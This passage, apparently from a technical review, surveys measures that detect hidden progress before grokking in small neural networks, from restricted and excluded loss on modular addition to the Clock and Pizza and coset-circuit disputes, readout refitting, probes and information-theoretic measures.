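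Hidden progress also occurs outside parity. Maennel and others (2018) and Atanasov and others (2022) had already shown that a network's internal representations can change before its loss falls much. *Awakening of the Buddha* (2026), a preprint, goes further by proving that, in one nonlinear network trained on the exact average gradient, the hidden layer can learn all the relevant directions in the input while the loss stays close to its starting value. At that point, a new output layer fitted to the hidden layer could predict well, even though the network's own predictions are still poor. The loss falls later. This result is stronger than the disjoint-PolyNet result in one respect, because the exact loss is nearly flat as well. For a broader class of tasks, the preprint proves only that the network learns the leading direction, in the limit of very small starting weights. It remains open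 whether the network goes on to learn the other directions and whether the loss then falls.

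## Measures built by reverse-engineering a small network

For most tasks, unlike sparse parity, researchers don't know in advance which weights should grow. They can still train a network, work out which algorithm it learned, and look for traces of that algorithm in earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues did this for addition modulo 113 and used the algorithm they found to build two measures, restricted loss and excluded loss.

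### An algorithm that adds angles

The main network is a one-layer transformer with four attention heads followed by 512 ReLU neurons. It takes two numbers, a and b, and outputs a logit, or raw score, for each of the 113 possible answers. To turn logits into probabilities, the network raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so an answer whose logit is 5 higher than another's gets about 150 times the probability.

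Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the possible pairs for 40,000 steps, with a weight decay of 1. Their optimiser multiplies the decay by the learning rate of 0.001, so the decay shrinks every weight by 0.1% at each step.

The trained network adds numbers by adding angles. If the numbers 0 to 112 are evenly spaced around a circle, about 3.19 degrees apart, then 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3 degrees. These angles add up to 477.9 degrees, which is the same position as 117.9 degrees because a full turn leads back to the same point. The number at that position is 37, the right answer.

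The network works with sines and cosines of these angles. Let w = 2πk/113, where the frequency k is the number of times the circle goes round as the numbers run from 0 to 112. For each of a few frequencies, the network does the following:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum, using two identities from school trigonometry:
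   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc),
   which equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller for every other c.
4. The logit for c is a weighted sum of these cosines over the frequencies.

Step 2 is the difficult one, because it needs multiplication and most of a network only adds. An attention head can multiply, because it scales the information it moves by a weight that also depends on the input. In two of the four heads, the information and the weight both follow a wave of the same frequency, so multiplying them gives products of sines and cosines. The other two heads mostly make the embeddings larger.

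A single frequency would give the right answer the highest score, but only by a small margin. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right one. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the scores from the two frequencies rules it out. The main network uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and this wrong answer would score about 1.4.

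### Evidence that the network uses this algorithm

Nanda and colleagues found the algorithm by noticing waves in the network's weights and activations. A Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, showed that the embeddings had noticeable strength at only six of the 56 distinct frequencies possible modulo 113. Later parts of the network used five of those six, which they call the key frequencies. A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each key frequency, explained 95% of the variance in the logits across roughly 1.4 million combinations of a, b and c.

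Waves could be a by-product of some other computation, so the ablations are better evidence:

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with simple wave formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the key frequencies from what the neurons pass to the output | 5.27 |

Giving all 113 answers the same probability would produce a loss of 4.73, so the network without its key frequencies performed worse than uniform guessing. Removing everything except the key frequencies improved performance, which suggests that the other components were noise. Removing any one key frequency also seriously harmed performance, while removing any one of the other frequencies did not.

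Four more networks, trained from different seeds, used the same algorithm with three or four key frequencies each, though the frequencies differed from seed to seed. The results also varied when Nanda and colleagues changed the prime, the amount of data or the number of layers, but every network that was trained with weight decay and generalised used some version of the algorithm.

### Restricted loss and excluded loss

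Both measures start from the network's logits at a checkpoint. For each possible answer c, the logits form a 113 by 113 grid with one value for every pair (a, b). A two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites the grid as a sum of 12,769 components. Each component is a constant, a wave in a or b alone, or a wave in a multiplied by a wave in b.

Restricted loss is the loss after setting all of these components to zero except the constant and the 20 that make up cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), four for each of the five key frequencies. It therefore tracks how well the network could do with only its final algorithm.

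Excluded loss instead removes the key-frequency components, keeps all the others and measures the loss on the training pairs. Removing these few components should sharply raise the loss of a network that relies on the angle-adding algorithm, but barely change the loss of one that has memorised the answers, because memorisation should not depend on particular frequencies. Excluded loss therefore shows how far the network could still fit its training data by memorisation alone.

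On the main network, the two measures divide training into three phases:

| | Memorisation (to step 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Falls | Flat | Low |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Test loss | High | Flat | Drops suddenly |

For about 8,000 steps, neither training loss nor test loss shows that a circuit is forming. Test loss drops suddenly during cleanup, after the network has already built a circuit that can add numbers it has never seen. The main change during cleanup is that weight decay removes the memorised answers, which had been overwhelming the circuit's output.

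### Why the test loss falls so late

Two toy calculations with invented logits show how this can happen.

On a training pair, memorisation and the circuit both favour the right answer. If the right answer always has a total logit of 12 and the other 112 answers have 0, the training loss stays at 0.0007, however much of the 12 each supplies. The excluded loss rises as the circuit takes over from memorisation. It is 0.0007 when memorisation supplies the whole 12, 0.25 when the circuit supplies 6, and 2.8 when the circuit supplies 10.

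On a test pair, the two parts of the network disagree. Suppose that the circuit gives the right answer a logit of 10, while memorisation gives one wrong answer a logit of 15. The other 111 answers get 0. As weight decay shrinks the memorised logit, the losses change as follows:

| Logit of the wrong answer | Test loss | Restricted loss | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5.0 | 0.005 | Wrong |
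| 11 | 1.3 | 0.005 | Wrong |
| 9 | 0.32 | 0.005 | Right |
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.005 | Right |

The circuit is the same in every row. In the top row, the test loss is worse than guessing, even though the network contains a nearly perfect solution. The answer becomes correct when the memorised logit drops below 10, so accuracy on this pair jumps suddenly even though the logit declines smoothly.

In the real network, the restricted loss kept falling during cleanup, so the circuit was still improving while the memorised answers faded. The boundaries between the phases also depend on how one reads the curves, and some of the sudden improvement may belong to circuit formation.

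Nanda and colleagues explain the order of the phases by the size of the weights each solution needs. Memorising requires larger weights as the number of training pairs grows, while the algorithm needs the same weights however many pairs there are. With enough data, the algorithm can reach a given loss with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. The network still memorises first, because the algorithm's parts are of little use until they work together.

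The experiments mostly fit this explanation. With 60% or more of the pairs, the networks generalised immediately. With 10 or 20%, they hadn't generalised after 40,000 steps. Modulo 53, where there are far fewer pairs to memorise, the networks never generalised at a weight decay of 1 but did at 5. In a control run without weight decay, which never grokked, excluded loss did not rise, so in this one negative run the measure gave no false alarm. (None of this establishes that the weight norm itself controls the timing, which takes direct intervention to test.)

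*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, a 2026 preprint, reaches a similar conclusion from two-layer networks without attention. It also describes grokking on modular addition as a three-stage process, in which weight decay prunes the frequencies that the final solution doesn't use.

### A measure that moves too late

Knowing the network's algorithm does not guarantee a measure that detects a sudden change early. Nanda and colleagues also tracked how far the network's weights concentrate on a few frequencies, using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. It is 0 when all frequencies have the same strength and close to 1 when one frequency has nearly all of it. If five of the 56 frequencies shared all the strength equally, it would be 0.91.

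On the main network, the Gini coefficient stayed fairly flat while the network memorised and rose sharply only during cleanup. On the other four seeds, it rose slowly through the first two phases and then quickly in cleanup. The sharp rise came at about the same time as the drop in test loss. The slow rise before it on those four seeds might give some warning, but nobody has tested an alarm based on it in these runs.

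The Gini coefficient of the embeddings can also miss generalisation altogether. Nanda and colleagues trained some networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, instead of weight decay. Six of these networks reached a test accuracy of about 99.6% or higher with coefficients of only 0.19 to 0.26, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 for the networks trained with weight decay in the same comparison. A detection threshold based on the weight-decay runs would have missed generalisation in these dropout runs.

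### The same method on another task

*A Toy Model of Universality* applies the same method to networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. Given two of the 120 possible rearrangements, each network has to output the rearrangement that results from doing one and then the other.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that these networks use matrices, which are square grids of numbers with their own rule for multiplication. It is possible to assign a matrix ρ(a) to each rearrangement a so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement:

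ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).

Mathematicians call such an assignment a representation. In the proposed algorithm, the embeddings hold ρ(a) and ρ(b), and the neurons multiply them to get ρ(ab). The output layer then scores each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes c. The trace is largest when c is the right answer. Modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)).

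The main network used two of the group's several basic representations. The sign representation records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the standard representation uses 4 by 4 matrices. The traces for these two explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Removing both from the logits raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.6, while removing everything else slightly improved the network.

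Restricted and excluded loss behaved much as before when computed with key representations instead of key frequencies. Excluded loss fell and then rose, restricted loss began to fall before the end of circuit formation, and test loss dropped during cleanup. Chughtai and colleagues describe the three phases as partially overlapping. The network learned the sign representation around step 250 and the standard one around step 50,000. In another run, learning representations at different times caused two separate episodes of grokking. A single restricted loss for all the key representations can fail to distinguish changes like these.

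They then examined networks trained on seven groups, with two kinds of network and four seeds for each. Removing the key representations ruined performance every time. Keeping only those representations, as restricted loss does, worked less consistently. For transformers trained on addition modulo 118, the average test loss was below 0.000001, but the restricted loss averaged 0.26. Either those networks relied partly on components that restricted loss excludes, or one or two unusual runs dominated the average. In either case, restricted loss made networks that had already solved the task look worse than they were.

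### Hindsight

Restricted and excluded loss can't be used to warn of sudden changes during training, because calculating them requires the finished network's key frequencies. This reliance on the finished network might also seem to make them weaker explanations, since it isn't surprising that a network moves towards its final state as it trains.

But if the circuit had formed in a single chance jump at step 9,400, restricted loss would have stayed high until then, even though the researchers knew the final frequencies. Restricted loss fell earlier, so although the researchers used hindsight to choose what to measure, that choice could not have created the gradual progress they found.

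Nanda and colleagues also suggest, in a footnote, a version that doesn't need the finished network and so could be computed during training. At each checkpoint, it computes the excluded loss with each of the 56 frequencies removed in turn and takes the highest value. They report that the new curves look broadly similar to the originals but don't show them. This version would still rely on knowing that networks solve this task with waves, and taking the highest of 56 values makes it more likely that one frequency will look important by chance.

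*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), a more recent preprint, includes a control for chance effects of this kind. It ranks frequencies by their strength in a network's first-layer weights, then measures accuracy after keeping or removing the strongest ones. For comparison, it does the same with randomly drawn frequencies, averaging over 20 draws for each network. The ranking uses no data and no later checkpoint, so in principle someone could repeat it throughout training. However, the preprint uses it to check which computation trained networks perform, not to give warning of grokking.

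### Clocks and pizzas

Another objection is that a network may solve the same task with a different algorithm, in which case the measure might track one that isn't there. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that fairly small changes to a network can change which algorithm it learns. They trained two transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and used the angle-adding algorithm, which they call the Clock. The other had constant attention, so it couldn't use attention to multiply, and it learned a different algorithm, which they call the Pizza.

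The Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between a and b. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the circle, so the network can find the sum by identifying that line. This needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute easily.

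The weakness of the method is that opposite numbers have their midpoint at the centre, where all the lines cross. On a clock face, 1 and 7 add up to 8 while 2 and 8 add up to 10, yet both pairs have the same midpoint. The logits of the two algorithms reflect this:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite on a circle. Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention network and found that the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits, and the Clock formula about 75%. The network got 32.8% of answers right with only one circle and 91.4% with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

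Restricted loss would probably also fall as a Pizza network trains. It keeps only the components that depend on a+b, which in effect replaces the extra factor with its average, 2/π or about 0.64. This leaves the Clock formula at 64% of its strength, which gives the right answer the highest score for every pair. The measure would therefore detect that a circuit was forming but miss the circuit's weakness on opposite pairs. A fall in restricted loss is evidence that the network is learning to use certain frequencies, but much weaker evidence of how it uses them.

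Later work disputes how different the two algorithms are. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) finds that the internal activations of the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues published have nearly identical shapes. Even the Clock network contains the flat disc that seemed typical of the Pizza. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of implementing an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about identifying a number from its remainders. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and only the right answer is in all the sets.

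If that is right, the objection barely weakens the case for using restricted loss on these networks. But Zhong and colleagues also found networks whose embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves rather than circles. Such a network may have no short list of key frequencies to keep, and restricted loss would then not be a useful measure.

### The dispute over rearrangements

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) challenged the matrix explanation for rearrangements more strongly. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, they recreated the set-up for five and six objects and concluded that the networks don't multiply matrices.

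In Stander and colleagues' account, most neurons test simple facts, such as whether object 5 ends up in place 1. The rearrangement applied first moves object 5 to some place j, and the other moves whatever is in some place j′ to place 1. Object 5 therefore ends up in place 1 exactly when j and j′ are the same. A neuron can check this by addition. It receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 depending on j, and 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on j′, so the total is zero only if j and j′ match. Five objects give 25 such facts, which together identify the answer. The rearrangements that share such a fact form a coset, so Stander and colleagues call this a coset circuit.

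They tested the account's predictions by changing parts of the trained networks. Reversing the sign of only one of the two inputs to the neurons should stop the values from cancelling, and accuracy fell from almost 100% to 0%. Reversing both should make no difference, and it didn't. A ReLU neuron also ignores negative totals, so it misses half of the mismatches. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should therefore help the network, even though it never trained that way. The loss fell and accuracy was perfect, which the matrix account does not predict.

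Stander and colleagues found that most of the evidence in *A Toy Model of Universality* is also consistent with coset circuits. For example, they proved that a network that counts shared cosets will produce logits that correlate with the traces of matrices it never computes. They could not reproduce the rest of the evidence. Except for the simple sign representation, they found no indication that the embeddings stored matrices or that the neurons multiplied them.

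The coset account seems better supported, because it led to surprising predictions that turned out to be right. It may still need revising, since Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, later proposed another circuit for these networks and used formal proofs to check it.

### What a measure is worth if its explanation is wrong

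Restricted loss for rearrangements is still informative even if the matrix account is false. It keeps only certain components of the output, and the ablations show that the network's performance depends on those components, whichever mechanism produces them. Their gradual improvement before grokking is therefore evidence of hidden progress.

The mistake matters to anyone who wants to know what is improving or how to change it. A researcher who tried to block the matrix multiplication would fail, because the network doesn't perform one. The measure could also misclassify circuits. Stander and colleagues found that neurons for the same type of coset could appear under different representations in different runs, even though they behaved identically, so a measure that tracks representations would count them as different circuits.

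A better explanation does not necessarily produce a better warning. Stander and colleagues measure how closely a neuron follows the cosets of a subgroup by adding up the variance of its values within each coset and dividing by its overall variance. The result is zero if the neuron gives the same value to all rearrangements in the same coset. For one neuron, it fell from 2.96 at step 100,000 to below 0.00001 at step 130,000. In a typical run, the median over all neurons dropped abruptly from about 1 to almost zero as the validation loss was becoming small. Although this measure came from the better-supported explanation, it changed about as late and as suddenly as the behaviour did, and later than the measure from the disputed explanation.

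Stander and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat a proposed mechanism as a theory until they have tested it thoroughly. Their case was easy by the standards of the field, with a tiny network, every possible input and two centuries of mathematics about the task, yet two teams still reached different conclusions. Anyone who builds a progress measure from a circuit in a language model will have much less to check it against.

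### Predicting the time of the change

Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that even a correct explanation of grokking doesn't tell us when it will happen. All five of their main runs had finished memorising by about step 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup then took different amounts of time in each, so the end of memorisation didn't determine when grokking occurred.

In the toy calculation for the test pair, a restricted loss of 0.005 shows that the circuit is ready. The timing of the change depends on whether the memorised logit is at 15 or 11 and how fast it is shrinking, and the restricted loss measures neither. A forecast would need a measure of the memorised part on unseen pairs and a rule for how quickly weight decay removes it.

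The explanation also has a gap before that stage. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), a preprint on two-layer networks, points out that showing how waves can solve modular addition doesn't explain why training should find them. Nanda and colleagues work backwards from the finished algorithm, so their analysis can't explain why a network settles on frequencies 14 and 35 instead of 2 and 9, or why one seed takes longer than another to build its circuit.

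## Measures that need no account of the algorithm

Restricted and excluded loss work only on networks that someone has already reverse-engineered. Other researchers have looked for measures that don't require this. Some of these measures test whether a network's hidden layers already contain the information it needs to answer correctly. Others summarize the network in a single number, such as the average distance between its embeddings.

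### Representation and readout

Most networks end in a layer that only computes weighted sums. The earlier layers turn an input x into a list of activations, φ(x), and the last layer multiplies that list by a grid of weights, W:

logits = W φ(x)

In the preprint *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) use this split to study grokking. They call φ(x) the representation (unrelated to the matrix representations of rearrangements) and W the readout. A network can fail on unseen examples because its representation lacks the right information or because its readout uses the information badly, and test accuracy can't distinguish these two causes.

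Their main measure of the representation is the critical dimension. Inputs with the same correct answer form a cloud of points in activation space. The procedure projects two clouds onto N random directions and checks whether a flat boundary can still separate them. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest N at which the clouds can be separated at least half the time. A low value means the clouds look separate from most directions, so a readout doesn't have to find one special direction.

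For example, suppose two clouds of points are centred at −2 and +2 on one axis, each with a spread (standard deviation) of 1 on that axis. The best boundary classifies 98% of points correctly, whatever the spread along a second axis. But a readout that projects the points onto the diagonal between the two axes classifies 98% correctly if the second spread is 0.1, and only 65% if it is 5. Testing only the best boundary would not detect this difference.

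Chou and colleagues tested the measure on addition modulo 113, rearrangements of five objects, and 40-bit parity with three hidden bits, using both transformers and simpler networks. In every combination of task and network, the critical dimension began to fall before test accuracy began to rise. Roughly 20 to 80% of the total fall on training examples, and 5 to 50% on test examples, came before that rise. Kumar and colleagues had earlier proposed that the features barely change at first, while the readout memorises, and start to reorganise only later. Under a strict version of that theory, the critical dimension should have stayed level until test accuracy started to rise.

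These shares are good evidence of hidden progress, but they are less useful as warnings. Nobody can calculate a share of the total fall until the run is over, and a change that is only 5% complete would be easy to miss. The shares also include the first stage of training, when the network was still fitting its training examples.

A second measure, called alignment, is high when examples with the same answer have similar activations and examples with different answers don't. Under idealised assumptions, it is proportional to how fast the loss of a new readout, starting from zero, would initially fall. In the rearrangement network that the preprint plots in detail, alignment was much higher on training examples than on test examples before grokking. The gap peaked about when training accuracy reached 100%, then shrank towards zero as the network generalised.

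Chou and colleagues conclude that the readout is biased towards the training examples before grokking, but their formula for alignment doesn't contain the readout's weights. Their alignment measurements directly show that the representation itself is better organised for the training examples, and that a new readout would therefore learn those first.

### When late improvement is misleading

Comparing the representation with the readout can also show that two cases of delayed generalisation have different causes. Chou and colleagues re-examined the handwritten-digit experiment from *Omnigrok*, in which the network starts with unusually large weights and trains on only 1,000 of the 60,000 images. At each checkpoint they trained a linear probe on the representation to predict the digit. Before test accuracy improved, the probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose, so the representation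 was getting worse. With normal starting weights and more images, the delay and these warning signs disappeared.

A researcher who saw only the accuracy curves would call both the digit network's training and modular addition grokking. But the digit network's representation showed no gradual improvement during the plateau for a progress measure to detect, so an alarm tuned on one kind of run could easily fail on the other.

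The preprint also uses the shape of the clouds to compare networks. In the simpler networks, the centres of different clouds came to point in more similar directions during training, while the directions in which the clouds spread out became less similar. Transformers did the opposite. This suggests that the two kinds of network learn differently, but the preprint is inconsistent about what the difference means. Its main text says that more similar directions of spread make clouds easier to separate, while its appendix says that they make clouds harder to separate.

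### Fitting a new readout

A more direct way to test a representation is to discard the network's readout and fit a new one. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* does this for modular addition. It saves the hidden activations at a checkpoint and finds the weights B that minimise

‖HB − T‖² + τ‖B‖²

where H holds the activations for the training pairs and T holds their right answers. The second term penalises large weights, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. This method, called ridge regression, has an exact solution and needs no further training of the network. The researchers then test the new readout on held-out pairs. They never install it in the network, so it can't affect the run.

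In their main experiment, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on addition modulo 31. They did 20 runs, each with new starting weights and a new choice of training pairs, and looked at steps 4,500 to 12,000, a window they had fixed beforehand. Throughout the window, the network classified every training pair correctly and the training loss varied by less than 8%, while accuracy on held-out pairs rose from zero to between 92% and 98%.

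The refitted readout passed 90% accuracy by step 6,500 in every run, at least 3,100 steps before the network's own output, which passed it between steps 9,631 and 11,665. At step 6,000, the refitted readout was more than 70% accurate, while the network's own output was at most 5.7% accurate.

The training loss was flat at around 1.5. Uniform guessing among 31 answers gives a loss of 3.4, and a loss of 1.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.22 for the right answer, which is enough to make it the most likely answer when the other 30 share the rest. Once the network gets every training pair right, the training loss measures only the network's confidence.

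### Why a new readout can succeed where the network fails

A toy example shows how the same hidden layer can support both a good readout and a bad one. Suppose each answer is +1 or −1, and one hidden neuron has learned the rule, so it outputs the right answer on every example. The layer also has 1,000 memory neurons, one for each training example. Each outputs 3 on its own example and 0 on the other training examples.

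The network's readout gives the rule neuron a weight of 1 and each memory neuron a weight of +1 or −1, matching the answer to its training example. Every training example then gets a score of 4 toward the correct answer. If a memory neuron fires by accident on an unseen example, and its own training example has the opposite answer, the score is 1 − 3 = −2 and the network is wrong.

The new readout is fitted to the same training examples, with a small penalty on the sum of its squared weights. Using only the memory neurons would take 1,000 weights of 1/3, whose squares add up to 111. Using only the rule neuron would take a single weight of 1. The best solution gives the rule neuron a weight of about 0.99 and each memory neuron about 0.003. The score on the unseen example becomes +0.98, which is correct, although the hidden layer has not changed.

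The network's own readout doesn't make this correction quickly because it already classifies the training examples correctly. In this case, it would improve on unseen examples only as training and weight decay slowly shrank the memory weights.

A new readout can succeed even when the representation has gained no information. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* proves that, in a specially constructed network, a new readout can be accurate from the first step while the network itself fails until much later. From the start, that network's hidden layer can express every possible function of the two numbers. This takes p²(p − 1)² neurons, or about 865,000 even for p = 31. The new readout improves because ridge regression selects a better solution from those the hidden layer could already express.

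The result also depends on the size of the activations. The penalty was fixed, but the hidden layer's weight norm fell by more than half during the window, which made the penalty effectively stronger. Some of the new readout's improvement may come from this change of scale.

### A refitted readout that arrives late

In the transformers, the new readout gave no warning. In all 30 runs, which used moduli 89 and 113, it reached 50% accuracy after the network did. The median delays in the three groups of runs were between 500 and 1,200 steps.

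The preprint attributes this to missing frequencies. The correct answers modulo 113 split into 56 frequencies of equal strength, and ridge regression fits the readout to all of them. But when the transformers reached 50% accuracy, their representations carried only 7 to 13 of these frequencies. The new readout can apparently fit the rest only by using memorised information, which causes errors on unseen pairs. In the one-hidden-layer networks, every frequency carried useful information, so the same method worked well.

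Keeping only the eight frequencies that were strongest on the training data solved the problem. In every run of the main group of ten transformers, the filtered readout reached 50% accuracy before the network did, by a median of 700 steps. But filtering the network's own logits in the same way gave about the same lead, so the benefit came from removing memorised terms, and the new readout added little.

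The filtered logits resemble restricted loss, a measure from Nanda and colleagues. Both show how well the network could do with only its main frequencies, but choosing the frequencies for the filtered logits requires only training data, not the finished network. Filtering still requires knowing that waves matter for this task, so the filtered logits are no longer a general-purpose measure.

### Probing for intermediate steps

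A new readout tests for the final answer, but probes can also test for the intermediate values that a network might need to calculate it. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* applies such probes to transformers trained on ten tasks, including binary addition and searching a graph of connected points.

In binary addition, each output bit is 1 if an odd number of three bits (the two input bits and the carry) are 1. This is a parity problem, which gives no partial credit for knowing only some of the bits. A network could therefore learn to calculate carries without any improvement in its loss, which fits the paper's suggestion that these tasks are all-or-nothing.

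The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each layer and position, using 10,000 examples that the network hadn't trained on, and tested the probes on 1,000 more. As a baseline, they probed networks with the same architecture but random weights, because a wide enough layer of random weights can preserve its input well enough for a probe to recover parts of it. The probes found some intermediate values, which the paper calls quiet features, before the loss fell sharply. This happened for addition, multiplication, breadth-first search (exploring a network of points outwards from a starting point) and finding the part of a list with the largest sum.

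Most of the paper's curves plot results against total training compute, not time within one run. Each point is a separate run with its own compute budget and a learning rate scheduled to fall over that run's length. Suppose a run with a small budget ends with a working carry but a high loss, and a run with ten times the budget ends with a low loss. The longer run may not have had a working carry one-tenth of the way through, when its learning rate was still higher. The paper also follows individual runs and finds that quiet features appear early in those too. A progress measure needs this within-run evidence, but the paper doesn't use it to calculate lead times.

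### Whether the network uses what a probe finds

A probe can find information that a network never uses. Suppose a layer has two activations, u and v, and the rest of the network uses only u. A probe trained on v may predict the carry perfectly, but deleting v would not change the network's output. Transformers make this more likely because each layer adds its results to a running total, where unused information can remain.

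To check for this, the researchers removed the direction that each probe had found. If the probe scores an activation vector x as w·x + b, the smallest change that makes the score zero is

x* = x − (w·x + b) w / ‖w‖²

For w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (2, 1), the score is 10. Removing the component of x along w gives x* = (0.8, −0.6), which scores zero, so the probe's score no longer distinguishes a value of 0 from a value of 1. For comparison, the researchers removed random directions.

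| Task | What they removed | Normal loss | Loss after removal | Loss after removing a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit addition | Carry | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.031 | 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 16-bit addition | Next bit of the first number | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 32-bit addition | Next bit of the first number | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.79 | 0.00004 |
| Breadth-first search | Queue of points to visit | 0.001 | 0.128 | 0.005 |

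The carry matters. The next bit of the first number doesn't seem to matter in 16-bit addition, although the probe can find it and any method of adding needs it. The network may keep another copy or read the bit from the input when needed. In 32-bit addition, the network performed worse than guessing when the same bit was removed.

The normal losses in the addition rows are almost zero, so these ablations must have used networks that could already do the task. They show that the finished networks depend on the carry, but not that the carry had any effect during the plateau. The probes also got worse again at the largest computing budgets, which suggests that some quiet features disappeared after the loss fell. The finished network may therefore not rely on the structure that a probe finds on the plateau.

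### Distances between embeddings

Other measures summarise a network in one number and don't look for any particular information. Gu and colleagues use the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers:

D = (1/p) × the sum of ‖φ(i+1) − φ(i)‖ for i from 0 to p − 1

where φ(i) is the embedding of i, and p counts as 0. In their account, evenly arranged embeddings let the network extend its answers from training pairs to nearby pairs. They compared D with the test loss for arithmetic modulo 47, 97, 211 and 379. The two curves had similar shapes in all four cases. As a warning signal this is a weakness, since a measure that moves with the test loss provides little that the test loss doesn't. Its main advantage is that it needs no test examples.

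It is also unclear what a fall in D means. Halving the length of every embedding would halve D without changing their arrangement, and weight decay tends to shrink embeddings. A good arrangement also doesn't have to put consecutive numbers close together. If a network used the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found in their main network, all at equal strength, the typical distance between consecutive numbers would be 1.67 times the length of an embedding, compared with about 1.41 times for unrelated random embeddings. In such a network, learning the circles would move consecutive numbers further apart, so a fall in D would have to come from shrinkage.

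Using the measure also requires knowing which numbers are neighbours. For addition, 5 is next to 4. For multiplication modulo 7, a more natural order is 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, where each number is 3 times the one before. Gu and colleagues also produced grokking in an image network, using pictures labelled with the sum of the categories of their four quarters. That network has no embeddings of numbers, so applying D to it would require a new definition.

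### Joint information and compression

*Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* needs neither an order of the inputs nor their labels. It uses O-information, which measures whether a group of neurons mostly repeat each other or carry information jointly. For n neurons, the standard formula is

Ω = (n − 2) H(all) + the sum over neurons i of [H(i) − H(all except i)]

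where H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. If three neurons all copy the same random bit, every entropy is 1 and Ω is 1 + 0 = +1. If two neurons hold independent random bits and the third holds their parity, each neuron has an entropy of 1, while any pair has an entropy of 2, and so do all three. Ω is then 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1. Positive values indicate repetition, and negative values indicate information that is visible only in combination.

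According to Chou and colleagues, the measure divides training into phases that match the behaviour of the training and test loss during grokking. This match makes it a reasonable description of a run but doesn't establish how much warning it could give. The calculation is also demanding. A layer of 512 neurons contains about 22 million groups of three, so researchers have to choose which groups to measure. Estimates from a limited number of examples can also be biased, and *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) cites a paper devoted to this problem.

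DeMoss and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, track the network's complexity during training. Compression-based measures like theirs rely on the idea that a lookup table takes more information to store than a rule. Storing the 3,831 training answers in Nanda and colleagues' set-up would take about 26,000 bits if the answers had no pattern. A rule for addition has the same short description however many pairs of numbers there are. Complexity should therefore rise as a network memorises and fall when it no longer needs the memorised answers.

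Measuring the network's complexity might not give early warning. In Nanda and colleagues' account, the network loses its memorised answers during cleanup, when test loss is already falling. Until then, it has to store those answers alongside the rule it is learning, so its complexity could stay high through most of the hidden progress.

Two other measures have similar problems. Merrill and colleagues, in *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023), found that the weights contributing to the output became sparser, but only as grokking began. Humayun and colleagues, in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here Is Why* (2024), count the regions into which a network divides its inputs, each with its own linear formula. This count falls, rises and falls again during grokking. Chou and colleagues point out that this measure needs tuning for each type of network and works only with neurons, such as ReLUs, whose response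 is made of straight lines.

Researchers have also proposed the local learning coefficient (roughly, how many independent weight changes affect the loss), spectral entropy (how evenly a matrix spreads its strength across directions), the commutator defect (how much the order of training steps matters) and the weight norm.

### How general these measures are

A measure can avoid reverse-engineering and still depend on choices that suit one task:

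| Measure | Tasks | Choices the researcher makes | Movement before the behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|---|
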